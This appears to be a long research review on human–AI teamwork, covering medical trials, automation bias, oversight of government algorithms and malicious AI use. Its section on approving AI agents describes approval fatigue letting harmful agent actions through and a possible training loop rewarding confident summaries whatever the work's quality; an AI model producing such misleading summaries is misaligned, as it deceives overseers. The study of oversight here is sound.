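The standard deviation measures how widely scores vary, and J, which is slightly below 1, corrects for small samples. Suppose people average 60 marks on a test with a standard deviation of 10. A gain of 0.64 would raise their average to about 66. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI would then beat about 74% of people without it. Synergy compares the pair with the person or the AI alone, whichever did better, so −0.23 means that the pair scored about 2 marks lower.

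People did better with AI in both analyses, but on average the pairs did worse than the better of the two alone. The margins of error overlap and the two analyses cover almost entirely different studies, so the change from −0.23 to −0.35 does not show that people have become worse at working with AI. Fewer than 9% of the effects in the update include a measurement of the AI alone, so most of these experiments could not show whether the person made the AI's work better or worse.

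A hospital may have good reason to keep a person involved even without synergy. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that people may prevent rare but very serious errors, which barely affect an average score.

### Conditions associated with better results

In the 2024 analysis, pairs of a person and an AI did better than either alone when the person was the better of the two (a synergy of 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (a synergy of −0.54).

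One experiment included in the analysis shows the contrast. It used the same design for different tasks, with an AI that was 73% accurate at both of these:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in pictures | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. Someone who can barely tell a fake review from a real one, for example, has little basis for overruling the AI.

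By contrast, the gain over a person working alone was larger when the AI was better at the task than the person, in both the 2024 analysis and the update. AI therefore tends to help people most on tasks where their input does least to improve the AI's results. As AI systems improve, this will probably be true of more tasks.

Dividing the work between a person and an AI may help. In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, the AI gave its input and a person made the final decision. Only three experiments assigned them different parts of the task in advance, and these showed slight synergy that could have been due to chance. In the update, division of labour was associated with larger gains and better synergy scores. The 2024 analysis also found better results when people created something, such as a text or an image, than when they chose from fixed options. Creative work may be easier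 to divide, since a person can supply the idea and leave the routine parts to the AI.

These comparisons are exploratory, like the one that linked explanations to larger gains. The researchers did not correct for the number of comparisons they made, and experiments that divided the work may also have used different tasks or better AI. Results also varied widely, and in both analyses over 90% of the variation came from real differences rather than sampling error. The average of 0.53 is therefore a poor guide to what a particular law firm or hospital should expect.

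AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction for the update. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, and an AI model from another developer checked further samples. Its decisions matched 90% of the agents' decisions about which abstracts to keep and 83% of those about full papers, and it found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes in 30 papers. These results are reassuring, but the samples were small. The true average gain may also be lower, because smaller experiments reported larger gains, perhaps because some with disappointing results were not published.

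### Breast screening in Sweden

*Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes the MASAI trial, which tested a division of labour between AI and radiologists on real patients. In Sweden's screening programme, two radiologists normally read every mammogram (breast X-ray). For half of the women in the trial, chosen at random, AI software gave the images a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read images scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

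Radiologists could see the score. For scores of 8 and above, the software could also mark suspicious spots, which the radiologists saw only after looking at the unmarked images. A radiologist always made the final decision on whether to recall a woman for more tests.

The table shows what happened to women in the AI group during the first part of the trial. It leaves out 306 women whose images the software could not score.

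| AI score | Women | Radiologists | Cancers found | Cancers per 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | One | 6 | 0.2 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | One | 30 | 4.7 |
| 10 | 2,875 | Two | 208 | 72.3 |

The trial therefore used second readers for only 7% of the women, but these women had 85% of the cancers found. Over the whole trial, radiologists made 44% fewer readings in the AI group than in the other group (61,248 compared with 109,692), according to Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025), in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*.

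A single radiologist might have missed cancers in the mammograms with low scores, so the small number found there does not prove that the scores were right. The trial's main measure was therefore interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between a clear screening result and the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening. Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*, report the final results for 105,934 women. The AI group had 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women, and the standard-reading group had 1.76.

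MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a margin set in advance. The margin was 20% more interval cancers. The ratio of interval cancer rates with AI to those without was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The AI method passed because 1.18 is below 1.20. But the interval also includes 1, so the trial did not establish that AI reduces interval cancers. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports a 12% reduction as a finding, but that figure comes from 82 cases with AI and 93 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

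There is stronger evidence that AI helped radiologists find more cancers. They found 338 cancers in the AI group and 262 in the other, with nearly the same rate of false alarms. Sensitivity was 80.5% in the AI group, compared with 73.8% in the other.

Some of the extra cancers may not have been worth finding. Counting both interval cancers and those found at screening, the AI group had 420 and the other group had 355. Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of cancers, so many of the 65 extra ones would probably otherwise have appeared after the two years or never caused any trouble. Finding a dangerous cancer years early may save a woman's life, but finding a harmless one exposes her to unnecessary treatment. The AI group had 23 more cancers that had not yet spread into surrounding tissue, the kind most likely to be harmless. About half of these extra cases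 were high-grade, and there was no increase in the lowest grade, which suggests that many were worth finding.

MASAI had no group in which AI read the images alone, so it shows a gain over the usual team of radiologists but cannot show whether radiologists with AI do better than AI alone. There is some evidence that the radiologists contributed. In the first part of the trial, the software flagged 490 women as being at especially high risk. Radiologists recalled 189 of them, and 136 of those recalled had cancer. Recalling all 490 automatically would have meant tests for another 301 women, though a few may have had cancers the radiologists missed.

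The trial used one AI product at one reading centre, where 14 of the 16 radiologists had more than five years' experience. Results from Germany suggest that the benefit extends beyond that centre. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, a review, describes a non-randomised study of 463,094 women in routine screening there. Radiologists using AI found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, and recalled slightly fewer women. Many Swedish regions have started to introduce AI-supported screening, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

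### Colonoscopy for American veterans

In a colonoscopy, a doctor guides a camera through the bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can analyze the video and draw a box around anything suspicious. It cannot steer the camera, so using AI alone isn't realistic, and the useful comparison is between doctors with the software and doctors without it.

Doctors using AI during colonoscopies did better than doctors working alone in randomised trials, but mostly not in studies of everyday practice. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, reports that across 44 trials, doctors found at least one adenoma in 44.7% of colonoscopies with AI and 36.7% without. In a three-month test at Zhou's own hospital, the rates were 40.1% with AI and 41.8% without, and the unit stopped using the software.

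The largest field study so far, covering about 334,000 colonoscopies, found a benefit. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) compared 42 randomly selected US veterans' hospitals and clinics that received AI devices with 97 that had to wait.

| Share of colonoscopies that found an adenoma | Before | After |
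|---|---|---|
| Sites that received AI | 50.7% | 54.9% |
| Sites without AI | 51.8% | 51.1% |

Adenoma detection rose by 4.2 points at the sites with AI and fell by 0.7 points at the sites without it, a difference of 4.9 points. Jason Dominitz had expected the devices to help weaker doctors most, but doctors at every level improved by similar amounts, according to GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*. The Veterans Health Administration has since decided to buy devices for all its sites.

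The study does not show that fewer veterans will get cancer. The researchers had no data on the size of the extra adenomas, which may have been mostly small ones that were unlikely to become dangerous. The devices did not increase detection of cancers or of serrated lesions, another kind of growth that can become cancer. GI & Hepatology News' *AI-assisted colonoscopy linked to higher adenoma detection* (2026) describes a separate analysis of American health records, in which colorectal cancers appeared between examinations at nearly half the previous rate when AI was used. But that analysis compared AI with earlier practice, so other improvements over the same period could explain part of the drop.

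### Do doctors lose their own skill?

A doctor who relies on the software might become worse at finding adenomas without it, a problem called deskilling. This matters when the software misses something or is unavailable because of a cyberattack or computer failure.

The main evidence comes from a study by Budzyń and colleagues, which Zhou's article reviews. It involved 19 doctors at four Polish centres, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software arrived with those done without AI in the three months after, when the same doctors used AI for some patients but not others. The table adds the AI-assisted results from The Hospitalist.

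| | Colonoscopies | Found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI, before it arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Without AI, after it arrived | 648 | 22.4% |
| With AI | 734 | 25.3% |

The 6-point fall in unaided detection was too large to be easily explained by chance, but comparing two periods cannot separate the effect of AI from anything else that changed. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, points out in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths* that the total number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382, so doctors may have been more tired or rushed. Osmani also doubts that doctors averaging almost 30 years' experience could lose real skill in three months, and thinks they may only have changed their habits. The study did not report how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects how much they find.

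Detection with AI was also lower than unaided detection had been before. That difference could be chance, but it would also be expected if patients or working conditions had changed for everyone, or if deskilling was real and the software only partly made up for it.

The later group of patients included more men, who are more likely to have adenomas, so that difference alone should have raised detection. Instead, detection fell, and the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for sex, age and other recorded differences between the groups. The study is therefore good evidence that unaided detection dropped at these centres, but much weaker evidence that AI caused the drop, or that the doctors had lost an ability rather than become less attentive.

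Two other studies found no such decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctors found a polyp, or growth, of at least 5 millimetres.

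| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the researchers took the AI away. The less experienced doctors had improved while using it, but the improvement did not clearly last. But the trial was too small to rule out deskilling. The margin of error for experienced doctors includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, almost as large as the Polish one.

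The studies may also have measured different things, because the Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI altogether, while the Polish doctors were switching between colonoscopies with and without it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that AI may weaken unaided performance only while doctors are still using it. But *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) found that unaided detection did not decline over three years in a Japanese hospital where half the examination rooms had AI. The doctors' additional practice during that time could have hidden some loss of skill.

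The American study did not test deskilling directly, but its main comparison included every colonoscopy at the sites with AI, whether or not the doctor switched it on. Any loss of unaided skill during the study was therefore too small to cancel out the benefit. This result is little evidence about trainees who have never learned to work without AI. Calafiore (2026), in *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels*, quotes an editorial's warning that the devices could cause gaps in trainees' skills and hide them until somebody takes the devices away.

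### Combining separate diagnoses

A person and an AI system can also make separate diagnoses, without the person seeing the AI's answer, and have a computer combine them. Researchers at the Max Planck Institute for Human Development and partner institutions tested this in *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (2025). They took more than 2,100 written medical cases that doctors had already diagnosed, gave the same cases to five language models, and combined the answers in different ways. Groups that mixed doctors and models were more accurate than doctors only or models only, whether individually or in groups. The mixed groups therefore achieved synergy, which the average human-AI pair in the two meta-analyses did not.

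The mixed groups did better because doctors and models tended to make different mistakes. Suppose three diagnosticians are each right 80% of the time, and the group gives the answer that at least two of them support. If their mistakes are unrelated, at least two will be right in 89.6% of cases (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2). If they all make the same mistakes, the group will still be right only 80% of the time.

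There are also many ways to get a diagnosis wrong. Doctors who are wrong for different reasons will often name different illnesses, while those who are right will name the same one. Agreement is therefore a sign that a diagnosis is correct, unless the diagnosticians tend to make the same mistakes. Language models trained on similar text may well do so, and a doctor can supply the answer they all missed.

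The study used written cases, so it does not show that patients would recover faster. A clinic would also have to pay for several opinions. The method depends on keeping the diagnoses separate. If the doctors consult the same model before answering, they may copy its mistakes, and the group would then count one error several times.

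## Can a human reviewer catch an AI system's errors and bias?

Many organisations have a person check an AI system's outputs before they take effect. Reviewers can also make errors, by missing the system's mistakes or by overruling it when it is right.

### When review adds errors

Suppose an AI system decides 1,000 yes-or-no cases and gets 50 wrong. A reviewer catches and corrects 40% of the mistakes, leaving 30. But the reviewer also overrules 3% of the 950 correct decisions, which adds about 28 new mistakes. About 58 decisions are now wrong, compared with 50 before the review.

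Review reduces the number of errors only if:

e × c > (1 − e) × w

- e is the system's error rate.
- c is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer corrects.
- w is the share of correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly overrules.

The table applies this to the same reviewer and different systems.

| System's error rate | Errors per 1,000 without review | Errors per 1,000 with review | Highest w at which review still helps |
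|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 200 | 144 | 10% |
| 10% | 100 | 87 | 4.4% |
| 5% | 50 | 58 | 2.1% |
| 1% | 10 | 36 | 0.4% |

The reviewer improves a poor system but more than triples the errors of a very good one. As systems get better, reviewers have to be more careful about overruling them. Telling reviewers to be more suspicious may not help, because they will probably overrule more correct decisions as well as more wrong ones.

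The formula gives every error the same weight, as an accuracy figure does, so a reviewer who prevents a few very serious errors may be worth having even if the total number of errors rises.

Reviewers who see one case at a time are unlikely to notice bias, and they can also introduce it. If they overrule 1% of correct approvals for men and 5% for women, the final decisions will be biased even if the system was not.

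### Why people miss a machine's mistakes

Automation bias leads to two kinds of mistake. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it. In a commission error, a person acts on a wrong output despite evidence against it. According to research summarised in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020), complex tasks and time pressure can make people rely too much on a system, while having to answer to others for their decisions weakens automation bias.

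People can also make the opposite mistake, known as algorithm aversion, and ignore a useful tool after seeing it fail. Researchers have mostly studied automation bias in tasks with a knowable answer, such as diagnosis, and algorithm aversion in forecasts of what people will do.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that shows how strong automation bias can be. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust the product, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

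| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got more than half of these cases wrong. The suggestions did not come from a real product, so the percentages may not apply to products in use.

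Reviewers also get bored. Gaube, Langer and colleagues note in *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) that people are poorly suited to long periods of passive monitoring. If a system is wrong 1% of the time, a reviewer will see about 99 correct outputs for each wrong one.

*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) reports on eight university tutors who spent three months checking an AI assistant's conversations with 159 statistics students. The tutors found the work repetitive and could not tell whether their corrections made any difference. A new filter that let them choose which conversations to read made the work more interesting, but they were still unsure whether the work mattered. Because the group was small and the stakes were low, the study tells us more about how the work feels than about how many errors reviewers miss.

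### Physicians and a failing AI

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether physicians would notice a reliable AI system starting to fail. They asked 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, and told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests.

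The researchers had edited the AI's advice by hand so that it got worse. It was right for 90% of the first ten recordings, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the ten after that and none of the last ten. For the last ten, the on-screen picture of the sound also came from a different recording, as a further sign that something was broken.

The physicians' accuracy fell from 81% in the first ten recordings to 58% in the last ten. In the first ten, they made almost twice as many mistakes as the AI, so they would have done better by copying it. In the last ten, the AI's advice was always wrong and there were only two possible answers, so the physicians' answers matched the wrong advice 42% of the time. They would have made some of these mistakes anyway, but they were more accurate without the AI's help.

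Few of the 48 physicians noticed that the AI was getting worse. Six mentioned it afterwards without prompting, and 18 did so when the researchers asked whether the system had changed.

Half of the physicians had to classify each sound before seeing the AI's advice, and could then change their answer. The researchers expected this cognitive forcing to help them resist bad advice, but in the last ten recordings this group was right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the advice first. Their unaided answers did not get worse during the experiment, but their confidence in those answers fell sooner than their trust in the AI did. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that physicians who disagreed with a supposedly 96% accurate system doubted themselves instead of the system.

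Other research has found that order does matter. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an article from Columbia University's Department of Biomedical Informatics, reports that people, including physicians, deferred more to an AI's recommendation when they saw it first. Cognitive forcing may therefore help in some settings, but a hospital cannot assume it will.

The heart-sound trial was small, and the AI failed faster and more completely than most real systems would. The physicians also had no patient in front of them and little other information. But they did not have a queue of patients to see, and Schlicker and colleagues think fatigue and time pressure would make oversight harder in practice.

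### Benefit claims and child welfare

Reviewers need information that the system does not have, or at least some way to check its output. In the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, for example, the tax authorities used a model to score applications by how likely they were to be inaccurate, as Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) explains. Officials reviewed the families it flagged, but nobody told them why it had flagged them.

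The model used Dutch citizenship as one of its inputs, according to DutchNews.nl (2021). An official who did not know this could not discount it, and might have treated the flag itself as evidence of fraud. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) reports that the authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of parents and carers, mostly from low-income families, and that people from ethnic minorities were disproportionately affected. The government resigned over the scandal.

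Reviewers did much better in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call screeners decide which reports of possible child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses government records to score each report from 1 to 20. A software fault then caused some of the tool's inputs to be wrong, often zeros, which made some scores wrong. The county disclosed the fault, and De-Arteaga and colleagues compared the scores screeners saw with the scores they should have seen.

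Screeners often made the right decision despite a wrong score. When the tool showed a score from 11 to 15, they called for an investigation in almost 60% of the cases where the score was too low, compared with about 30% of the others. Investigators then offered services in more than half of the cases with scores that were too low, but in only 15% of the others. Screeners were worse at spotting scores that were too high, except at the top of the scale.

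De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons for this success. Screeners knew what the caller had said and could look up the original records, which were still correct. They had also learned the job before the tool arrived, so new screeners who have always used it may not do as well. The screeners corrected individual cases without finding the software fault, though they might have found it if the tool had displayed its inputs.

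Screeners also narrowed a racial gap that the tool would have produced on its own. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) compared the share of children the county chose to investigate with the share it would have investigated if it had followed the tool automatically.

| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
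|---|---|---|---|
| Screeners, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Screeners with the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |

The gap between the groups when screeners used the tool was about the same as before the tool arrived, so the screeners mainly kept the tool from adding to the disparity and did little to reduce what already existed. A smaller gap is not always fairer, because the groups may differ in how many children are in danger.

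It is unclear whether the screeners were more accurate than the tool. The researchers first found the tool 4.5 points more accurate, but after the county sent corrected data, they found the screeners 2 points more accurate. They now draw no conclusion about which was better. They measured accuracy partly by whether children later went into foster care, which depends on whether the county investigated.

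*Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) provides stronger evidence, from a randomised trial of a similar tool in another American county. Teams of about five social workers could consult the tool for some reported families, chosen at random, but not for others. Children in the group with the tool had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although the overall rate of investigation did not change.

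The teams did not choose which children to investigate by score alone. The tool predicted from past records whether a child would go into foster care, while the teams also knew about the new allegation and could consider whether an investigation would help. Notes from their discussions suggest that the tool led them to pay more attention to changes in a family's circumstances. Grimon and Mills estimate that the teams did better than the tool would have done alone, but they could not test this directly because legal and practical constraints ruled out letting the tool decide.

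### Judges who overrule risk scores

Judges' discretion seems to have widened racial gaps in some American courts. De-Arteaga and colleagues summarise a 2019 study by Alex Albright of bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges saw risk scores but could overrule them. The racial gap in detention grew after the scores were introduced, because judges overruled the recommendations for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants more often when the defendant was Black, and because judges in whiter counties followed the recommendations more closely.

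Differences between counties in how often judges follow the tool's recommendations can create a racial gap in release rates, even if every judge treats all defendants alike. Suppose two counties each have 1,000 low-risk defendants whom the tool recommends releasing. In the first county, 900 are White and 100 are Black, and judges follow the recommendation 90% of the time. In the second, 300 are White and 700 are Black, and judges follow it 60% of the time. Overall, judges release 82.5% of the White defendants but only about 64% of the Black defendants with the same risk scores. Checking each judge separately for bias would not reveal this gap.

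### The case against relying on oversight rules

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) argues that requiring human oversight can make matters worse. Green examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. Of these, 20 restricted decisions made "solely" by a machine, 14 stressed that people must keep their discretion, and seven called for "meaningful" human involvement.

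An agency can get around a ban on solely automated decisions by having someone approve every output without looking closely. Green argues that giving reviewers discretion does not solve the problem either, because most studies find that people are bad at judging when to overrule an algorithm. Judges in several parts of the United States, for example, have often overruled recommendations to release defendants. None of the policies defined "meaningful" oversight, and some guidance suggested that reviewers should regularly disagree with the system. By the arithmetic above, reviewers who disagree more often just to look independent may add more errors than they remove.

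Green's larger objection is that oversight makes it easier for an agency to adopt a system it should not use at all. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS scores in sentencing, partly because judges kept their discretion. It upheld one man's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same sentence without the score. Green points out that this reasoning is contradictory, because a score is useful only if it changes some decisions, and then it has to be good enough to do so.

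Oversight rules can also shift blame onto junior staff. After Detroit police arrested an innocent Black man because of a false face-recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. The chief had also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green thinks the police leaders and companies that deployed the system were more responsible than the officers who trusted it.

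Green proposes requiring agencies to justify using an algorithm before they adopt it. An agency that plans to rely on human oversight should first test whether people can do the job, starting with volunteers and then its own staff. The public or an elected body would have to approve the plan, and the agency would then keep monitoring how staff used the system.

The strongest evidence against Green's pessimism comes from child welfare. Green mentions the Allegheny result as an exception, and Grimon and Mills's trial has since shown that workers with discretion can use a score well. But the trial also supports Green's proposal, because it is the kind of test Green wants agencies to run. Some of Green's objections would remain even if reviewers were perfect, because some uses of an algorithm are unjust however well people review them.

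### What effective oversight requires

Gaube and colleagues accept that badly designed oversight can create an "illusion of control", but think that organisations can design it better. This matters partly because Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems. They judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe, and describe three increasingly difficult ways to achieve this:

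- **Handover.** A person takes control when the system fails or reaches the limit of what it can do.
- **Error detection.** A person recognises a wrong output and decides whether to overrule it.
- **Synergy.** A person overrules bad outputs and also follows good ones, so that intervening adds few new mistakes.

An organisation that only needs handover might train staff to keep a service running when the software fails. Synergy is a much higher standard, and the average human-AI pair in the meta-analyses did not meet it.

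Oversight can also happen in three layers. Real-time oversight means checking or stopping individual outputs. In systemic oversight, developers or other specialists review many outputs together and can retrain or redesign the system. In compliance oversight, someone checks that the organisation follows laws and contracts, and can demand changes.

Systemic oversight can catch faults that a reviewer of single cases would miss. Suppose a hospital buys an AI system that should be 96% accurate, but its accuracy drops to 60%. A physician who sees ten cases may attribute a few odd results to chance. A specialist who compares 100 outputs with confirmed diagnoses would expect about four mistakes and find about 40. Similarly, comparing approval rates by race can reveal a bias that isn't visible in any single file. Schlicker and colleagues recommend such monitoring because hospitals and developers are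 better placed than busy physicians to spot these patterns.

Each layer depends on what its overseers know and can do. Gaube and colleagues ask whether overseers have the right information, notice it, interpret it correctly, and have the authority and practical means to act. The Dutch officials lacked basic information about the flags. Most physicians in the heart-sound trial heard the evidence but did not conclude that the AI had failed.

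Gaube and colleagues turned their framework into a template and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring example, it exposed a risk that two overseers might each leave a problem to the other. The template can find gaps in a plan, but nobody measured whether it reduced harm. It answers Green's question about how oversight might work, but does not provide the evidence Green would require before an agency relied on it.

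### Approving what an agent does

Reviewing becomes harder when an AI agent carries out a long task on its own. Each loan decision gives a reviewer one output to check, but an agent may search files, write code, send messages and change its plan before it finishes. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that current agents make effective oversight harder and weaken the skills it requires.

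Many agents ask the user for permission as they work. After enough requests, users stop reading them closely, which Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue. Suppose an agent asks for approval 200 times a day, and two of those actions would cause damage. Checking each request for 30 seconds would take 100 minutes. If the user catches each harmful action 90% of the time, at least one gets through on 19% of days. If fatigue lowers the catch rate to 40%, at least one gets through on 84% of days.

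Wrongly refusing an action may cause only a short delay, while approving a bad one may permanently delete a customer's records. Review can therefore be worthwhile for dangerous actions even if most refusals are mistaken. Mitchell and colleagues recommend asking the user to review only decisions that need human judgement, and letting software check simpler matters. The agent could also finish a logical unit of work and show all the changes at once, so that the user can see how they fit together.

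Deskilling is also a risk, since programmers who no longer write code get less practice at recognising bad code. Tired users' approvals could also affect future agents if developers treat them as a sign of good work and use them in training. Training would then favour confident summaries that are easy to approve, whether or not the work behind them is sound. Mitchell and colleagues present this feedback loop as a possibility and have not measured it.

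Employers can test how well reviewers catch errors by planting known ones in the agent's work. If a reviewer catches eight of 20, the catch rate is about 40%, and the employer might respond with a break, a change of task or more training. The test works only if planted errors are about as hard to spot as real ones, and it does not measure how often the reviewer rejects good work. Employers could also track whether review times are getting shorter, but Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is a form of workplace surveillance and that staff may learn to satisfy the measure instead of checking carefully.

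They also suggest rotating staff, having them regularly work without AI, and ensuring that reviewers do not benefit from approving the AI's output. Another suggestion is to have users record their own view before seeing the agent's recommendation, which resembles the method that failed in the heart-sound trial. Few of these measures are supported by evidence from agents in everyday use.

Some critics expect people to adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine gives people results to judge, while an agent takes actions they have to authorise. Others expect better explanations or better-behaved agents to solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues agree that better tools would help, but point out that no display can fix a reviewer's exhaustion, and that training agents on human approval depends on people judging the agents' work well.

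Human reviewers may be unable to approve every action when AI agents work in groups. No team of reviewers could have kept up with the roughly 1,200 agents that communicated during OpenAI's evaluation in July 2026. Gaube and colleagues suggest that such systems may need limits on their actions, set before they are switched on.

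## How is AI used maliciously, and which remedies reach it?

A bank with a biased loan model usually has some reason to fix it. In malicious use, the user is the adversary, so remedies have to work through somebody else, such as the company that runs the model, the platform that spreads its output or the person who answers a scam call.

### Fraud by impersonation

Criminals use AI to copy a person's voice or face and then ask for money in that person's name. Bengio and colleagues describe executives who authorised transfers of millions, and ordinary people who sent smaller sums to someone posing as a relative. These cases show that the method works but not how common it is, because most of the evidence comes from databases of reported incidents, and embarrassed victims often don't report the fraud.

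Even a complete count of AI frauds would not show how much harm AI adds, because impostors phoned people before voice cloning existed. Suppose 1,000 calls with cloned voices succeed 30 times, and the same callers would have succeeded 20 times using their own voices. A database could record 30 AI frauds, although AI added only ten.

### Sexual images made without consent

Bengio and colleagues report that in a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, 2.2% (about 350) said someone had used AI to make intimate images of them without their consent. This excludes victims who never found out. Most targets are women and girls. Schools have also reported pupils using "nudify" apps to generate nude images of classmates from ordinary photographs.

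In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X could get its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs by typing a short request. Grok posted the results publicly, which gave outsiders an unusual chance to measure the problem. The New York Times (2026) found more than 4.4 million images in nine days and conservatively estimated that 1.8 million of them sexualised women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British non-profit, estimated 3 million sexualised images over 11 days, including about 23,000 of children. Its estimate is higher partly because it covers more days and includes men and children.

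Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that CCDH examined a random sample of 20,000 images out of 4.6 million. The estimate for children therefore rests on only about 100 images, and sampling error alone means the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. CCDH also did not examine the original photographs or establish who had consented, according to Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images*. But even if the people shown had consented to half of the 3 million images, about 1.5 million would still have been made without consent.

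X limited the feature to paying users on 8–9 January and restricted it further on 14 January, though the separate Grok app reportedly continued to digitally undress people. Governments in Britain, India, Malaysia and the United States began investigations. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, can fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026).

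The wider response took much longer. In September, Ofcom (2026) warned technology companies that they had only weeks left to introduce measures to stop illegal intimate images from spreading. A European Union ban on AI nudification tools took effect in early December. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) asks whether Europe needed more rules or only had to enforce its existing ones, and regards the European Commission's investigation of Grok as the test.

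### Influence operations

In experiments, AI-generated content changes people's minds about as well as content from ordinary people. The table shows three studies that Bengio and colleagues list. The figures are percentage-point changes in belief or agreement, which the studies measured in different ways.

| Topic | Participants | Effect of AI content | Effect of human content |
|---|---|---|---|
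| Political propaganda | 8,221 | 21.2 | 23 |
| Policy issues | 25,982 | 9 | 8 |
| Trivia questions | 1,242 | 17 | 9 |

There is much less evidence of an effect outside the laboratory. AI companies that investigated influence operations that used their systems found little sign that people shared the material widely. Only about 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media is classified as AI-generated, although this figure excludes fakes nobody noticed.

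One likely reason is that reaching an audience costs more than writing for it. If a propagandist spends $10,000 on writing and $90,000 on distribution, making the writing free cuts the total by only 10%. People in experiments also read what researchers give them, while voters can scroll past it or hear the other side. These findings come from research published before December 2025, and AI agents that can run accounts and hold long conversations might reduce distribution costs too.

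### Cyberattacks

Criminals and state-backed hackers use AI. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored the risk of each account's AI use, and the share at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the period to 56% in the second. Better detection may explain part of the rise. They chose accounts with enough detail to analyse, so the sample does not show how common such misuse is. The scores also do not measure whether attacks succeeded.

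Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One, an espionage campaign that the company links to Russia, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. In another, suspected members of an extortion group stole more than a terabyte of data from a technology provider, including millions of payment card records. Anthropic says it chose the most notable cases rather than typical ones.

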